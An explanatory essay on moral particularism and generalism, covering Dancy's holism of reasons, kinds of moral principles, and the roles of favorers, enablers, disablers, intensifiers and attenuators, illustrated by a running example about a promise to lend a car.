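# Moral Particularism, Moral Generalism and the Holism of Reasons

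## Moral principles and the ways of rejecting them

Moral generalism and moral particularism are opposing families of views about the place of principles in morality. Generalists hold that principles such as "keep your promises" or "do whatever produces the most happiness" play some fundamental role, either in making actions right and wrong or in good moral thinking. Particularists agree that some actions are right and others wrong, and that people can often tell which, but they deny that any of this rests on general principles. Jonathan Dancy has done more than anyone to develop particularism, chiefly in *Moral Reasons* (1993) and *Ethics without Principles* (2004), and much of the later literature responds to him.

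Maya has promised to lend her brother her car for the weekend. On Friday evening he comes for the keys, drunk, and means to drive off at once. Her promise counts in favor of handing over the keys, and the danger to him and everyone else on the road counts against it. Each of these considerations is a reason, which is something that counts for or against an action without settling the matter. Philosophers also call such reasons contributory or *pro tanto*, from the Latin for "to that extent". A consideration's valence is the direction in which it counts. Here the promise has a positive valence, the danger has a negative one, and the color of the car has none. The verdict is the overall judgment that takes all the reasons into account, and here it is surely that Maya ought to keep the keys.

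People who agree on that verdict can still disagree about whether the promise gives Maya a reason to lend the car. Perhaps it does but the danger outweighs it, in which case she may owe her brother something, such as an apology or a lift. Or perhaps a promise to lend a car gives no reason at all to let a drunk man drive it. The second answer points toward the holism of reasons, which is the claim that a feature that is a reason in one case may be no reason, or an opposite reason, in another. Holism is the particularists' best-known argument.

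### What a principle is

Dancy distinguishes two meanings of "Keep your promises" in *Moral Particularism*, his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry. As an absolute principle, it means that breaking a promise is always wrong, whatever reasons favor it, so Maya does wrong if she keeps the keys. As a contributory principle, it means only that breaking a promise always counts against an act. Maya can accept this and still think it right to keep the keys, because other reasons may count for more. But each contributory principle covers a single consideration, which leaves open how the considerations add up. Some philosophers try to rank the principles by importance, while others leave the weighing to judgment.

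Absolute principles are easy to refute because a single permissible exception is enough. The exception can be written into the principle, but the new version then needs defending too. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* uses the example of killing: the principle against killing fails in cases of self-defense, and "killing is wrong except in self-defense" fails when the defender overreacts. Dancy also objects that absolute principles leave no room for moral conflict. Suppose one principle makes every breach of a promise wrong and another makes every act that keeps a drunk driver off the road right. Keeping the keys would then be both wrong and right overall, which is impossible, so one of the principles must be false. Maya's sense of being pulled in two directions would be only a mistake about which principles there are. A theory with a single absolute principle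 avoids this problem. Classical utilitarianism, for example, holds only that the right action is the one that produces the greatest total happiness. Dancy can only reply that more than one kind of thing matters morally, which a convinced utilitarian will not accept.

Principles also differ in what philosophers want them to do. A standard explains why actions are right or wrong, while a guide is suited to helping someone decide what to do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) illustrates the difference with the stock market. "Buy low and sell high" explains what success in investing consists in but is useless to someone deciding what to buy, whereas "have a diversified portfolio" is much better advice but explains much less. Utilitarians usually treat their own principle as a standard. Following Mill, they think it seldom helps an individual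 to consult it, and that people do better with familiar maxims about honesty and promises. Some go further and argue that the principle implies that people should reject it as a way of thinking, because those who constantly calculate happiness produce less of it. Kant, by contrast, seems to have meant his categorical imperative, the requirement to act only on maxims that one could will as universal law, to be both a standard and a guide.

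Not every true generalization about morality is a standard. According to Väyrynen's *Reasons and Moral Principles*, a standard must hold for possible cases as well as past ones, and it must make no essential reference to particular people, places or times. Hitting someone is no less wrong because it happens on a Friday. A standard must also be informative. If "murder" simply means "wrongful killing", then "murder is wrong" is true but uninformative, and particularists can accept it. The requirements for a guide are different and in some ways weaker. A guide must help conscientious people act well more reliably than they would without it, but it can sometimes lead them wrong and need not work like an algorithm. Väyrynen borrows an example from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, in which someone has to judge whether "no vehicles in the park" applies to a Jeep placed there as a war memorial.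 The need for judgment in applying principles does not separate the two sides, since generalists accept it as readily as particularists.

Particularists and generalists both accept one general truth about morality, that moral properties supervene on non-moral ones. This means that two situations cannot differ morally without also differing in some non-moral respect. If Maya is right to keep the keys, then anyone in a situation like hers in every non-moral respect would be right to do the same.

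Supervenience guarantees that there are exceptionless generalizations linking a complete non-moral description of a situation to a verdict, but both sides generally do not count these as principles. A complete description of Maya's evening includes the color of the car and the weather in another country, and a generalization that includes these details alongside the drunkenness does not explain why she should keep the keys.

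### How the dispute arose

Particularists often look back to Aristotle. He warned against asking for more exactness in ethics than the subject allows, thought that moral generalizations hold only "for the most part", and wrote that "judgment depends on perception". Scholars still disagree about whether this makes him a particularist. Generalism has no equally obvious founder, probably because its great figures defended it only by defending principles of their own. Kantians and utilitarians argued over which principle was correct and had little occasion to ask whether there had to be a correct principle at all.

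A. C. Ewing was perhaps the first modern philosopher to draw the particularist conclusion. In *The Morality of Punishment* (1929) he argued, on one reading, that consequentialism (the view that only outcomes make actions right) and deontology (the view that some duties hold regardless of outcomes) were the only plausible ways of basing morality on principles, that neither was defensible, and that morality therefore had no basis in principles. A year later, W. D. Ross proposed a more modest kind of principle, which this argument had not ruled out. He listed several "prima facie duties", including duties to keep promises and to show gratitude. Each duty always counts but can be outweighed, and Ross saw no use in trying to state exceptionless principles about what a person ought to do overall. He was therefore a generalist about which considerations count and close to a particularist about what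 to do overall, so later particularists have treated him as both an ally and a target.

Ross's term "prima facie duty" has caused confusion because it suggests a duty that exists only at first glance, like a duty not to lie that seems to apply until one notices that everybody is playing a bluffing game. Ross meant a real duty that other duties can outweigh. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he later apologized for the expression, and "pro tanto" is now the usual term.

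Dancy's more immediate opponent was R. M. Hare, who made universalizability central to moral thought. This is the requirement that anyone who judges one case must judge every relevantly similar case the same way. Hare thought that it led to a form of utilitarianism with a sharp division between standards and guides. Dancy called his own conclusions in *Moral Reasons* the "mirror image" of Hare's. He took Hare to assume that a feature that is a reason in one case is a reason with the same valence in every case. Dancy named this doctrine atomism and set his own holism against it, though other philosophers dispute his reading of Hare. In *Ethics without Principles*, a review of Dancy's book, Chappell (2005) reports that Dancy said Hare invented the word "particularism".

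The other main source was John McDowell, whose papers of 1979 and 1981 drew on Wittgenstein. On this view, a person can use a concept consistently even when nobody can write down a rule for its use in other terms. If that holds for moral concepts, there may be no finite list of descriptive features that matches the actions that count as cruel, and the lack of one does not suggest that people who use the word are confused. McDowell tends not to use the particularist label. David McNaughton, then a colleague of Dancy's, took up the idea in *Moral Vision* (1988) and tied it to moral realism, the view that there are moral facts. For some time generalism had no comparable literature. Schroeder (2007) remarks in *A Matter of Principle* that no one had set out to defend generalism as such until then-recent replies such as *Principled Ethics* (2006), by Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge.

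### Five ways of rejecting principles

By 2005, "particularism" covered many positions. McKeever and Ridge (2005), in *The Many Moral Particularisms*, complained that this variety had made it harder to evaluate any of them properly. Their book *Principled Ethics* distinguishes five, which a review in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* lists. Each has a corresponding generalism, which is its denial.

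| Position | Claim | Kind of claim |
|---|---|---|
| Principle eliminativism | No moral principle is true. | Metaphysical |
| Principle skepticism | Nobody has good reason to believe in any true moral principle. | Epistemic |
| Principled particularism | No finite set of principles captures every moral truth. | Metaphysical |
| Anti-transcendental particularism | Moral thought and judgment do not depend on a supply of principles. | Disputed |
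| Principle abstinence | People ought not to rely on moral principles. | Practical |

Eliminativism is the boldest of these views, but it is often restricted. A philosopher may deny that any principle connects purely descriptive features to moral ones and still accept that the justice of an act always counts in its favor. In his half of the symposium *Particularism and Moral Theory* (Cullity and Holton 2002), Cullity ranks the possible versions by strength. According to the weakest, which Ross could have accepted, no finite list of descriptive conditions ever guarantees a verdict. A stronger version also rules out contributory principles in descriptive terms, such as "breaking a promise always counts against an act." According to the strongest, even the cruelty of an act sometimes fails to count against it.

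The skeptic doubts that there are true moral principles but does not claim that there are none. One argument for skepticism is that brilliant people have searched for true principles for centuries without any candidate winning wide agreement, and a natural explanation is that there are none to find. This is rather weak evidence, because the subject may simply be hard, and philosophers have not reached agreement on particularism either. Still, the argument shows why someone might have the skeptic's doubts.

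Principled particularism is Holton's own proposal, and it turns on the order of two quantifiers. Let *X* stand for a finite set of true moral principles and *v* for a true moral verdict. Holton's particularist rejects the first of these claims and accepts the second:

- There is an *X* such that, for every *v*, *X* together with the non-moral facts entails *v*.
- For every *v*, there is an *X* such that *X* together with the non-moral facts entails *v*.

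On Holton's account, every moral verdict follows from some set of principles, but no finite set yields them all. The restriction to finite sets is needed because, given supervenience, an infinite list of every possible action with its correct verdict would trivially capture everything. Holton compares this with arithmetic, where Kurt Gödel's work shows that no finite set of axioms yields all and only the truths of first-order arithmetic. Nobody concludes from this that arithmetic is arbitrary or that its truths lack proofs. Moral principles could likewise justify each verdict, provided, on Holton's account, that each principle carries an implicit clause saying that nothing further is relevant. But they could not serve as a method of discovery, because a person facing a new case would not know which set of principles to begin with.

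Holton's proposal may not count as particularism. Chappell suggests that a view is not particularism if Elizabeth Anscombe would have accepted it, because she was as firm a generalist as anyone. Yet Anscombe denied that every moral question is settled by some principle. Holton's particularist holds that each true moral verdict is justified by a set of principles, and so gives principles a wider reach than she did. Accepting the proposal still means giving up a lot, since it is incompatible with Kantianism and utilitarianism as their defenders normally understand them.

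### What Dancy denies

Dancy's formulation has shifted. In the encyclopedia he describes a "trenchant" version, on which there are no defensible moral principles at all, and a more cautious one, which he thinks is the strongest that can be defended. On the cautious version, there may be some moral principles, but the rationality of moral thought and judgment in no way depends on them. This version is harder to refute, because discovering one true principle would refute both eliminativism and skepticism, but a cautious particularist could accept it without giving up the view. In *ethics without principles*, an interview with Marshall, Dancy combines the two lines of thought. He holds that every contributory principle of Ross's sort is open to counterexample, and adds that he knows "of no real need for moral principles".

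Schroeder points out that Dancy once took particularism to be a position in moral epistemology, about how people come to know what is right, but by 2004 regarded it as a position in moral metaphysics, about what makes things right. Yet the official formula, which concerns the possibility of "moral thought and judgement", still sounds like a thesis about thinking. Read literally, it also seems too easy to prove. Chappell compares moral thinking without principles to typing an entire novel with one's elbows. It is certainly possible, but the question worth asking is whether people can do it well. Väyrynen adds that many generalists accept that some moral agents rely on no principles, and claim only that such agents are unlikely to get things reliably right. He therefore restates the particularist thesis as one about morality itself, which on this view "in no way depends" on true or valid principles.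 This formulation seems better. It also explains why the debate has moved toward claims of dependence, because anyone who thinks that there are moral truths but no principles must think that those truths do not depend on principles, while someone can accept that moral truths do not depend on principles without denying that there are any.

Schroeder suggests, more specifically, that Dancy's target is what he calls Clarkean generalism, after the eighteenth-century rationalist Samuel Clarke. This is the view that nothing is wrong unless something is intrinsically wrong, meaning wrong in its own right and so in all circumstances. Moral theory then searches for a short list of intrinsic wrongs, and every other wrong act is wrong because, in the circumstances, it is a way of committing one of them. On this reading, Dancy denies that morality must have a core of intrinsic wrongs. But even if he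 refuted Clarkean generalism, he would not have refuted generalism as a whole. Some theorists hold that whatever is wrong is wrong because God forbids it. As Schroeder understands them, they do not regard even disobeying God as intrinsically wrong, so they offer a general explanation of every wrong act without being Clarkeans.

Principle abstinence belongs to a different argument, about how to live. Dancy calls principles "crutches" that a morally sensitive person would not require and that may even lead their user into error. The worry is that principles may distract people from details of the situation. If Maya goes through her principles about promises and drunk drivers, she may never notice that her brother is frightened and trying to get away from somebody. Whether people who rely on principles miss more than people who don't is an empirical question, and Väyrynen thinks particularists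 have so far offered too little evidence about it.

### Holding one view without another

Someone can be a particularist about standards and a generalist about guides. They might think that no principle explains why promise-breaking is wrong when it is, because the explanation varies too much from case to case, and still want Maya to grow up with the rule "keep your promises unless somebody will get hurt". Whether a rule is a good guide depends on facts about people, such as their haste and self-interest, that have no obvious bearing on what makes actions right. Chappell raises a version of this combination as a possibility for Dancy's theory, which might be true at the level of an "archangel", Hare's figure of a being with unlimited powers of moral thought, while ordinary people would do better to publicize and follow some simpler code. Conversely, a utilitarian who believes that people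 act best when they never consult the principle of utility accepts it as a standard and recommends abstaining from it as a guide.

Cullity argues, in his symposium with Holton, that views about principles are distinct from views about reasons. Roger Crisp and Joseph Raz deny both that exceptionless principles connect descriptive conditions to verdicts and that reasons change their valence. Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith believe in such principles but are prepared to accept that reasons change their valence. A reader therefore cannot safely infer a philosopher's position on either question from the label "particularist" alone.

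At the start of *Principled Ethics*, Schroeder distinguishes six conceptions of a moral principle, five ways of rejecting principles, and two further yes-or-no questions on which particularists may differ, for up to 120 possible positions (6 × 5 × 2 × 2). Not all of them are deeply distinct. For instance, denying that any principles are fit to guide action arguably amounts to advising people not to be guided by any. Schroeder still concludes that philosophers should take up each thesis separately instead of attacking or defending "the tradition" as a whole, because different theses matter for different reasons. If morality has no standards, Kant and Sidgwick were looking for something that does not exist. If it has standards but no useful guides, their theories may survive, but the rules that parents teach their children need another look.

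## How a reason can change direction from case to case

If Maya's promise gives her no reason at all to hand the keys to a drunk man, then a feature that usually counts in favor of an act doesn't do so here. Holists claim that every feature that is a reason for or against an action in one possible case is, in some other possible case, a reason of the opposite valence or no reason either way. *Applications in the Theory of Practical Reasons* (2013), a seminar handout on Dancy's work, gives much the same formulation.

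Holism is a claim about what is possible. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on particularism and generalism points out, it is compatible with some feature having counted the same way in every case that has ever come up. Perhaps every pain that anyone has caused has counted against causing it. A holist needs only one coherent imaginary case to the contrary. In an example from *Moral Reasons*, Dancy supposes that every right action causes Satan pain, and he thinks Satan's pain is no reason against acting rightly.

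The claim also depends on how much a reason includes. In *Contours of the Practical Landscape*, McNaughton and Rawling formulate one part of a very thorough holism, on which every reason can reverse. On their formula, if a fact *F* favors someone's doing an action in circumstance *C*, then there is a different circumstance, *C\**, in which *F* counts against their doing it, and vice versa. If a reason included every detail of the situation, *F* could never hold outside *C*, and the formula would be false for a trivial reason unrelated to valence. Holists therefore take reasons to be fairly small facts, such as "I promised" or "it's cold", that can hold in many different situations.

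*Strong holism* is the view that there are no invariant reasons, which would keep the same valence in every possible case. *Weak holism* is the view that there may be invariant reasons, but a feature doesn't have to be invariant to be a reason. *Ethics without reasons?*, a discussion of Dancy's 2004 book, draws this distinction and raises more objections to the strong version. A single invariant reason would refute strong holism, and one candidate is the fact that an action makes an animal suffer. Cullity (2002) rejects strong holism on similar grounds in *Particularism and Presumptive Reasons*, although he agrees with Dancy that some reasons vary. Weak holism is compatible with such examples, and Dancy has moved toward it. He now says that if there are invariant reasons, they are invariant because of their particular content, not because they are reasons. Weak holism is still incompatible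 with atomism, which requires every reason to be invariant.

### Gone, reversed or outweighed

An example supports holism only if a feature that is usually a reason for something stops being a reason or becomes a reason against it. If the feature still counts in the usual direction but is outweighed by stronger reasons, atomists can accept the example.

Dancy's main example in his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry concerns belief. Something looks red to you, which is normally a reason to believe that it is red. But you also believe that a drug you took a moment ago has swapped the two colors in your vision, so that whatever is blue looks red to you and whatever is red looks blue. The red appearance is now a reason to believe that the thing is blue, and it no longer supports believing that the thing is red. If it did, looking again in better light and still seeing red should make that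 belief a little more reasonable. Instead, the second look makes it more reasonable to believe that the thing is blue. An atomist could insist that the appearance supports "it's red" directly and supports "it's blue" more strongly once you take the drug into account, but it is hard to see what the first of these reasons contributes.

Dancy's practical example is less secure. The fact that an act is illegal is often a reason not to do it, but it can be a reason to do it for someone protesting against a law that interferes in private life. The illegality certainly counts in favor of the protester's act, which would not be a protest if it were legal, but it may also count against it. McNaughton and Rawling argue that a single fact can count both ways at once. In Moscow in midwinter, the cold is a reason to wear a coat, but it is also a reason not to for a visitor who wants to impress their hosts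 by going without one. Similarly, a protester who thinks that people owe some respect even to bad laws would see the illegality as a reason both for and against the act. It stops counting against the act only if the law has no claim to obedience here. That is plausible for some intrusive laws, but it is a further moral judgment that the example takes for granted.

The encyclopedia's other entry uses the example of a funny remark. Among friends, the fact that a remark would be funny is a reason to make it. If the remark would also be offensive, the humor may be no reason at all. If the offense merely outweighed the humor, there would still be slightly more reason to make a funny insult than a dull one, and anyone who kept quiet would be giving up something worthwhile. That may be true of mild teasing, but a joke that humiliates a grieving colleague doesn't seem any better for being funny.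 Humor can also be a reason against making a remark. During a minute's silence, a funny remark would make people laugh, whereas a dull one might pass unnoticed.

Some of Dancy's examples are closer to everyday morality. Borrowing a book from you usually gives me a reason to return it to you, but he thinks it gives me none if you stole the book from a library. *Applications in the Theory of Practical Reasons* sets out three ways of resisting examples like these:

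- An atomist can reject Dancy's judgment about the case. Dancy thinks that a child's pleasure in squashing worms counts against squashing them. A utilitarian can reply that the pleasure does count in favor, and that people who recoil are judging the child and not the act.
- An atomist can argue that Dancy has named only part of the reason. The whole reason for returning the book is that I borrowed something *that you rightfully own*, and this always counts.
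- An atomist can say that the varying reason is derivative, meaning that it counts only because it is connected with some more basic reason. Having done something before is sometimes a reason to do it again and sometimes a reason not to, but perhaps only because repetition is sometimes fun and sometimes dull.

The second reply covers the most cases. Its success depends on whether your owning the book is part of my reason or only a condition that enables the borrowing to be a reason.

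Schroeder raises a different challenge in *Holism, Weight, and Undercutting*. He argues that a reason that seems to have vanished may only have become very weak. Suppose you see Tom Grabit leave the library, pull a book from under his shirt and run off cackling. This is a good reason to believe that Tom stole a book. If Tom has an identical twin, many philosophers judge that what you saw is no longer any reason to believe that Tom did it. But if he has two identical siblings, concluding that Tom is the thief would be an even worse mistake, so it seems that you still had some reason in the one-twin case, and that the extra sibling weakens it. Schroeder's explanation is that people usually mention only reasons worth taking into account, so they hear "there is a reason" as "there is a fairly weighty reason" and deny it when the weight is low. He concludes that the apparent holism of reasons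 is compatible with only their weight being holistic.

This explains some disappearing reasons well, but it doesn't explain reversals. If three siblings are equally likely to be the thief, the chance that it was Tom is one in three, which is still far higher than before you saw anything. Adding siblings brings the support closer to zero, but what you saw never becomes evidence that Tom is innocent. In the drug case, by contrast, the fact that something looks red is evidence that it is blue.

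### The argument from other kinds of reasons

Since about 2000, Dancy has relied less on collecting examples and more on an argument that moral reasons should behave like other reasons. The handout reconstructs it in steps:

1. Reasons for belief are holistic.
2. Ordinary, non-moral reasons for action are holistic.
3. Aesthetic reasons are holistic.
4. If all of these are holistic, then moral reasons are holistic too.
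5. Therefore, moral reasons are holistic.

Dancy treats the first three steps as common ground. He says that nobody has ever thought of denying the first, which he illustrates with the color drug, and that nobody has really debated the second. For the third, he points out that a metaphor can be telling in one poem and trite in another. The handout questions whether everyone accepts the first step. Many epistemologists would say that facts about how things look are not the basic reasons for belief in such cases. The color drug may also be unrepresentative, since it is much harder to invent a drug that would reverse your reasons for believing that 1 + 2 = 3 or that you exist.

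The second step faces a similar problem. Cold weather is a good reason to wear a coat in one place and a reason not to in another, but it matters only because of what it leads to, such as discomfort or the admiration of one's hosts. An atomist expects derivative reasons like this to vary. *Ethics without reasons?* likewise objects that Dancy's examples in general are not examples of ultimate reasons. To establish the second step in the form he needs, Dancy would have to show that ultimate reasons vary too.

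Dancy gives two arguments for the fourth step. First, nobody has managed to say where the boundary between moral and other reasons lies, so it would be odd if reasons on either side had a deeply different logic. Second, if moral reasons had to be invariant while other reasons did not, there would be two quite different kinds of rationality, which he finds incredible. These arguments have some force, but things on either side of a blurred boundary can differ greatly, as night and day do.

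Schroeder reports in *A Matter of Principle* that the generalists McKeever and Ridge think moral reasons and reasons for belief have different structures. On their view, there are relatively few moral reasons and relatively few things that can defeat them, whereas anything can be evidence for anything and almost anything can defeat it. Schroeder thinks it more natural to start by assuming that both are simply reasons. But the difference has a plausible explanation. One thing is evidence for another because of some connection between them, such as the way eyes normally respond to red objects, and a drug or a trick of the light can break almost any such connection. If suffering matters in itself, and not as a sign of something else, there is no such connection to break.

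An atomist can go further and deny that morality is special, suggesting that in every area of life derivative reasons vary while basic reasons stay the same. The argument from unity cannot rule this out, because it shows at most that moral reasons are as variable as other reasons. Dancy himself describes the result as a sort of presumption, and it supports only weak holism, because nothing about reasons in general could show that every moral reason changes its valence in some case.

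### Can one case show that a feature always counts?

Dancy also asks how anyone could know that a reason is invariant. Ross's answer was "intuitive induction", in which a person sees that a promise counts in favor of an act in one case and immediately grasps that promises must count in favor everywhere. Ordinary induction, by contrast, generalizes from many cases. Dancy asks what someone could notice in a single case that would reveal anything about all the others.

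He thinks the only available answer is an isolation test. A feature is relevant in a case if and only if it would decide the matter in any case where it was the only relevant feature. If Maya's promise passes this test on Friday, it passes on every other day, because the test concerns an imaginary case in which only the promise is relevant, whatever Friday's other circumstances are. A feature that is relevant in one case would then be relevant in every case, as Ross supposed.

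Dancy's main objection is that every feature passes the test. If the color of the car were the only relevant feature of Maya's situation, it would decide what she ought to do, so the test cannot distinguish relevant features from irrelevant ones. Removing the word "relevant" makes the test worse, because we would then have to imagine an act with only one feature, and no act could be kind without also happening somewhere and involving somebody. Dancy adds that some features may give reasons only when other features do so too, and testing features one at a time will miss them. He compares the procedure to measuring a footballer's contribution to a win by asking how the match would have gone with nobody else on the field.

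These objections seem to succeed against the isolation test. A natural replacement is to compare two cases that differ only in the feature in question. This can show that the promise makes a difference against one background, but holists and atomists disagree about whether it would make the same difference against another. The failure of the isolation test leaves atomists without this explanation of how anyone could learn from one case that a reason is invariant, but it does not show that atomism is false.

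### Holism about value

A parallel dispute concerns what makes things good. G. E. Moore held in *Principia Ethica* (1903) that the value of some wholes, which he called organic unities, need not equal the sum of the values of their parts. But he also thought that a thing's intrinsic value, the value it has in itself and not as a means to something else, depends only on its intrinsic properties, so it cannot change when only the thing's surroundings do. Moore therefore thought that the parts keep their value and the combination adds to the total or takes away from it, whereas Dancy holds that the parts themselves change in value.

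*Brown and Moore's Value Invariabilism vs Dancy's Variabilism* (Fletcher, 2010) illustrates the difference with the pleasure of feeling admired. Suppose Maya enjoys believing that her boss admires her. Most people would think this pleasure is worth more if he does admire her than if he secretly loathes her. The figures below for Moore's view follow Fletcher's, and those for Dancy's view show what the pleasure would have to be worth to produce the same totals.

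| Case | View | Maya's pleasure | Boss's attitude | Added by the combination | Whole |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| He admires her | Moore | +5 | +5 | +10 | +20 |
| He admires her | Dancy | +15 | +5 | 0 | +20 |
| He loathes her | Moore | +5 | −5 | −10 | −10 |
| He loathes her | Dancy | −5 | −5 | 0 | −10 |

Dancy also allows a part to contribute less value to a whole than it has within that whole, so a whole can be worth less than the sum of its parts but never more.

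Because both views can reach the same totals, we cannot decide between them by judging which situation is better overall. Campbell Brown argued for Moore's view in *Two Kinds of Holism about Values* (2007), partly on grounds of simplicity. The pleasure has a single value on Moore's view but a different one for each kind of surroundings on Dancy's, and Brown thinks these extra values are unnecessary. Fletcher replies that Moore needs just as many values, because he has to evaluate a new whole for each attitude the boss might have. That seems right, and it leaves the two views about equally complicated. Fletcher thinks Dancy's is, if anything, more faithful to the original judgment, which was about the pleasure and not a larger whole containing it.

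Dancy (2003), in *Are there organic unities?*, defends his view by appealing to an essential link between values and reasons, and Brown defends Moore by appealing to the same kind of link. If whatever has value gives people some reason to protect or promote it, the dispute depends on whether there is still any reason to protect Maya's pleasure when her boss loathes her. Someone who thinks there is can agree with Moore that the pleasure is still good, but someone who thinks there is none must deny that it has value.

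## Favoring, enabling, disabling, intensifying and attenuating

If a feature is a reason in one case and not in another, some other difference between the cases must explain why. Dancy accepts this, and his explanation is that a fact can affect a reason without being a reason itself. His main example in *Ethics without Principles* is a short piece of practical reasoning, which Vorobej (2012), in *Hybrid Arguments and Moral Relevance*, examines line by line. In slightly simpler wording, it runs:

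1. I promised to do it.
2. Nobody forced me to promise.
3. I can do it.
4. No stronger reason counts against doing it.
5. So I do it.

On Dancy's view, only line 1 is a favorer, a consideration that itself counts in favor of the act. Lines 2, 3 and 4 are enablers, but they don't all enable the same thing. Line 2 enables the promise to be a reason, because a promise forced out of me would give me no reason to keep it. Line 3 is a condition on reasons of every kind, since nobody has a reason to do what they cannot do. In *Turning on Default Reasons*, McKeever and Ridge (2007) call this a global enabler, and a condition on one kind of reason, such as line 2, a local enabler. They are generalists, but they agree with Dancy that ability is not part of the reason. If you promised to meet someone for lunch, your reason to go is just that you promised.

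Line 4 works differently. If there were a stronger reason against keeping the promise, the promise would still count in favor of the act, but I ought not to do it. So line 4 enables the promise to settle what I ought to do, rather than to be a reason. Dancy calls it an enabler "of a rather different style", and Vorobej thinks Dancy never manages to explain what that style is.

Changing the details of Maya's promise produces the other roles. Suppose her brother is sober this time and wants the car for the weekend.

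| Role | Effect | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Favorer | Counts in favor of lending the car | Maya promised to lend it. |
| Enabler | Allows the promise to be a reason | Nobody forced her to promise. |
| Disabler | Stops the promise from being a reason | Her brother got the promise by threatening her. |
| Intensifier | Strengthens the reason | Nobody else could lend him a car. |
| Attenuator | Weakens the reason | His neighbor would gladly lend him one. |

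*Applications in the Theory of Practical Reasons* adds "flippers" to this list, which turn what would have been a reason for something into a reason against it, as the color drug does. It also allows these conditions to affect one another. For example, the fact that nobody else could lend Maya's brother a car is an intensifier, and excellent buses would attenuate it.

### Telling the roles apart

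Dancy tests for an enabler by considering what would have been the case without it. Without line 2, he says, line 1 would not have favored the act. Vorobej points out that "without" has to mean that the line is false, not that it is left unsaid, because I can still do things when nobody mentions that I can. Even then the test can go wrong. Suppose Maya can hand over the keys because they are in her pocket, but otherwise they would have been on the hook by the door and she could still have handed them over. The keys' being in her pocket helps to make her promise a reason, but the promise would have been a reason anyway. *Applications in the Theory of Practical Reasons* objects more generally that Dancy's own argument against defining favorers by what would have happened otherwise also applies to enablers. It seems better to ask whether a fact helps to explain why something else is a reason.

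To tell an intensifier from a second favorer, we can take away the original reason and see whether the other consideration still favors the act. On Vorobej's definition, one premise supplements another if it is irrelevant to the conclusion on its own, the other premise is relevant on its own, and the two together give a stronger reason than the other alone. In Dancy's example, a woman is in trouble and needs help, and my being the only other person around strengthens my reason to help her. If she needed nothing, my being the only one there would give me no reason to do anything. If I also owed her a favor, that would be a favorer, because it would be a reason to do something for her even if she were not in trouble. The definition of an attenuator is the same except that the two premises together give a weaker reason. In Dancy's example of an attenuator, the trouble is all the woman's own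 fault.

The test's result depends on wording. "It's all her own fault" implies that the woman is in trouble, which is already a reason to help her. Vorobej suggests reading it as "whatever trouble she may be in is her own fault", which gives no reason either way. Dancy's version of line 2, "My promise was not given under duress", similarly implies that I made a promise. "Nobody forced me to promise" avoids this, since it is also true of people who have promised nothing, and it gives them no reason to act.

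The same test casts doubt on an example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on particularism and generalism. The entry suggests that a funny remark's power to break an overly somber mood may intensify the reason its humor provides. But if a dull remark would break the mood, that would also be a reason to make it. So the power to break the mood looks like a second favorer, and the only intensifier is the fact that the mood is too somber.

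Some philosophers think Dancy distinguishes more roles than he needs. McKeever and Ridge, for example, argue that enablers and disablers are two ways of describing the same thing. If an act would give someone pleasure, we can say that the pleasure is a reason unless sadism disables it, or that it is a reason only if the absence of sadism enables it. Dancy accepts that the absence of an enabler is a disabler, and McKeever and Ridge see no grounds for denying that the absence of a disabler is an enabler. They seem to be right. The point causes little trouble for the examples above, but it matters more for default reasons, which are supposed to need no enabler.

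Vorobej goes further and reduces all the roles to favoring and supplementing. On this account, line 2 supplements line 1 because it rules out one way of defeating the case for keeping the promise. But this confuses the strength of an argument with the weight of a reason. If I learn that nobody forced Maya to promise, I can be more confident that she has a reason to lend the car, but I don't learn that the reason is weightier than I thought, as I do when I learn that nobody else could lend one. Vorobej also assumes that if I promised under duress, it must be false that I ought to do what I promised. But if a bully forces me to promise to visit my sick father, I may still have to visit him for my father's sake, because duress removes only the support that the promise itself gives.

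### Disabled or outweighed

A disabled reason and an outweighed one can lead to the same verdict. If Maya's brother got the promise by threatening her, she may keep the keys because the promise gives her no reason to hand them over. If she promised freely but urgently needs the car to take a friend to hospital, the promise still gives her a reason to hand them over, but her friend's need is a stronger reason to keep them. Chwang argues that a coerced promise has no moral force. A mugger who makes someone promise to mail him money gains no claim to it.

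The difference affects what else Maya ought to do. If she promised freely, she should first look for a way to help both people, such as giving her brother the car once her friend is safe. If she takes her friend to hospital, she should probably apologize to her brother and perhaps pay for his train. She owes none of this to a brother who threatened her, at least not because of the promise. If the friend recovers, a free promise means that Maya ought to lend the car, but a coerced one gives her no more reason to lend it than she had before she made it.

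Regret is a less reliable sign. Maya could feel bad about breaking a promise that never bound her. Her brother might also deserve some help because he has planned his weekend around the car, even if the promise counts for nothing. And if Schroeder is right that some reasons only seem to vanish because they have become very weak, her promise might still give her a reason too weak to notice. Removing the opposing reasons is a better test, since even a very weak reason should decide the matter when nothing counts against it.

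The better test cannot settle Maya's original case, in which her brother was drunk. His drunkenness creates the danger that counts against lending him the car, but it may also disable the promise, and imagining him sober removes both effects. We can only ask whether the promise means she owes him a lift, and people who disagree about whether the promise still counts will probably disagree about that too.

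### Complete reasons

Some atomists reply that Dancy has named only part of a reason, and that these conditions are also part of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry attributes versions of this view to Jonathan Bennett, Roger Crisp, Brad Hooker and Joseph Raz. Metz (2018), in *Reasons and Oughts*, quotes Raz's definition of a complete reason, which consists of all the facts that serve as non-redundant premises in a sound deductive argument whose conclusion is that someone has a reason to do something.

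One argument for complete reasons is that a fact can be a reason only if it is enough for there to be a reason. Coerced promises show that promising is not enough, so the reason must be something more, such as having promised freely. Raz argues from the idea that nothing about value is arbitrary. If a promise is a reason in one case and not in another, something explains the difference. He thinks whatever is relevant to evaluating an act must be part of the reasons for or against it, because that is what reasons are. Metz reports that Crisp relies on the distinction between derivative and ultimate reasons, and thinks holism is interesting only if ultimate reasons vary.

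In his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, Dancy describes how a generalist would build a complete reason for keeping a promise. The generalist starts with "I promised to do it". A promise to do something immoral may give no reason to do it, so the reason becomes "I promised to do it, and it isn't immoral". Promises made under duress are also exceptions, so the generalist adds that nobody forced me to promise. The generalist can also add that I am able to do it, along with any condition needed to handle the next counterexample. Dancy sees no obvious stopping point, but he allows that people may eventually run out of counterexamples.

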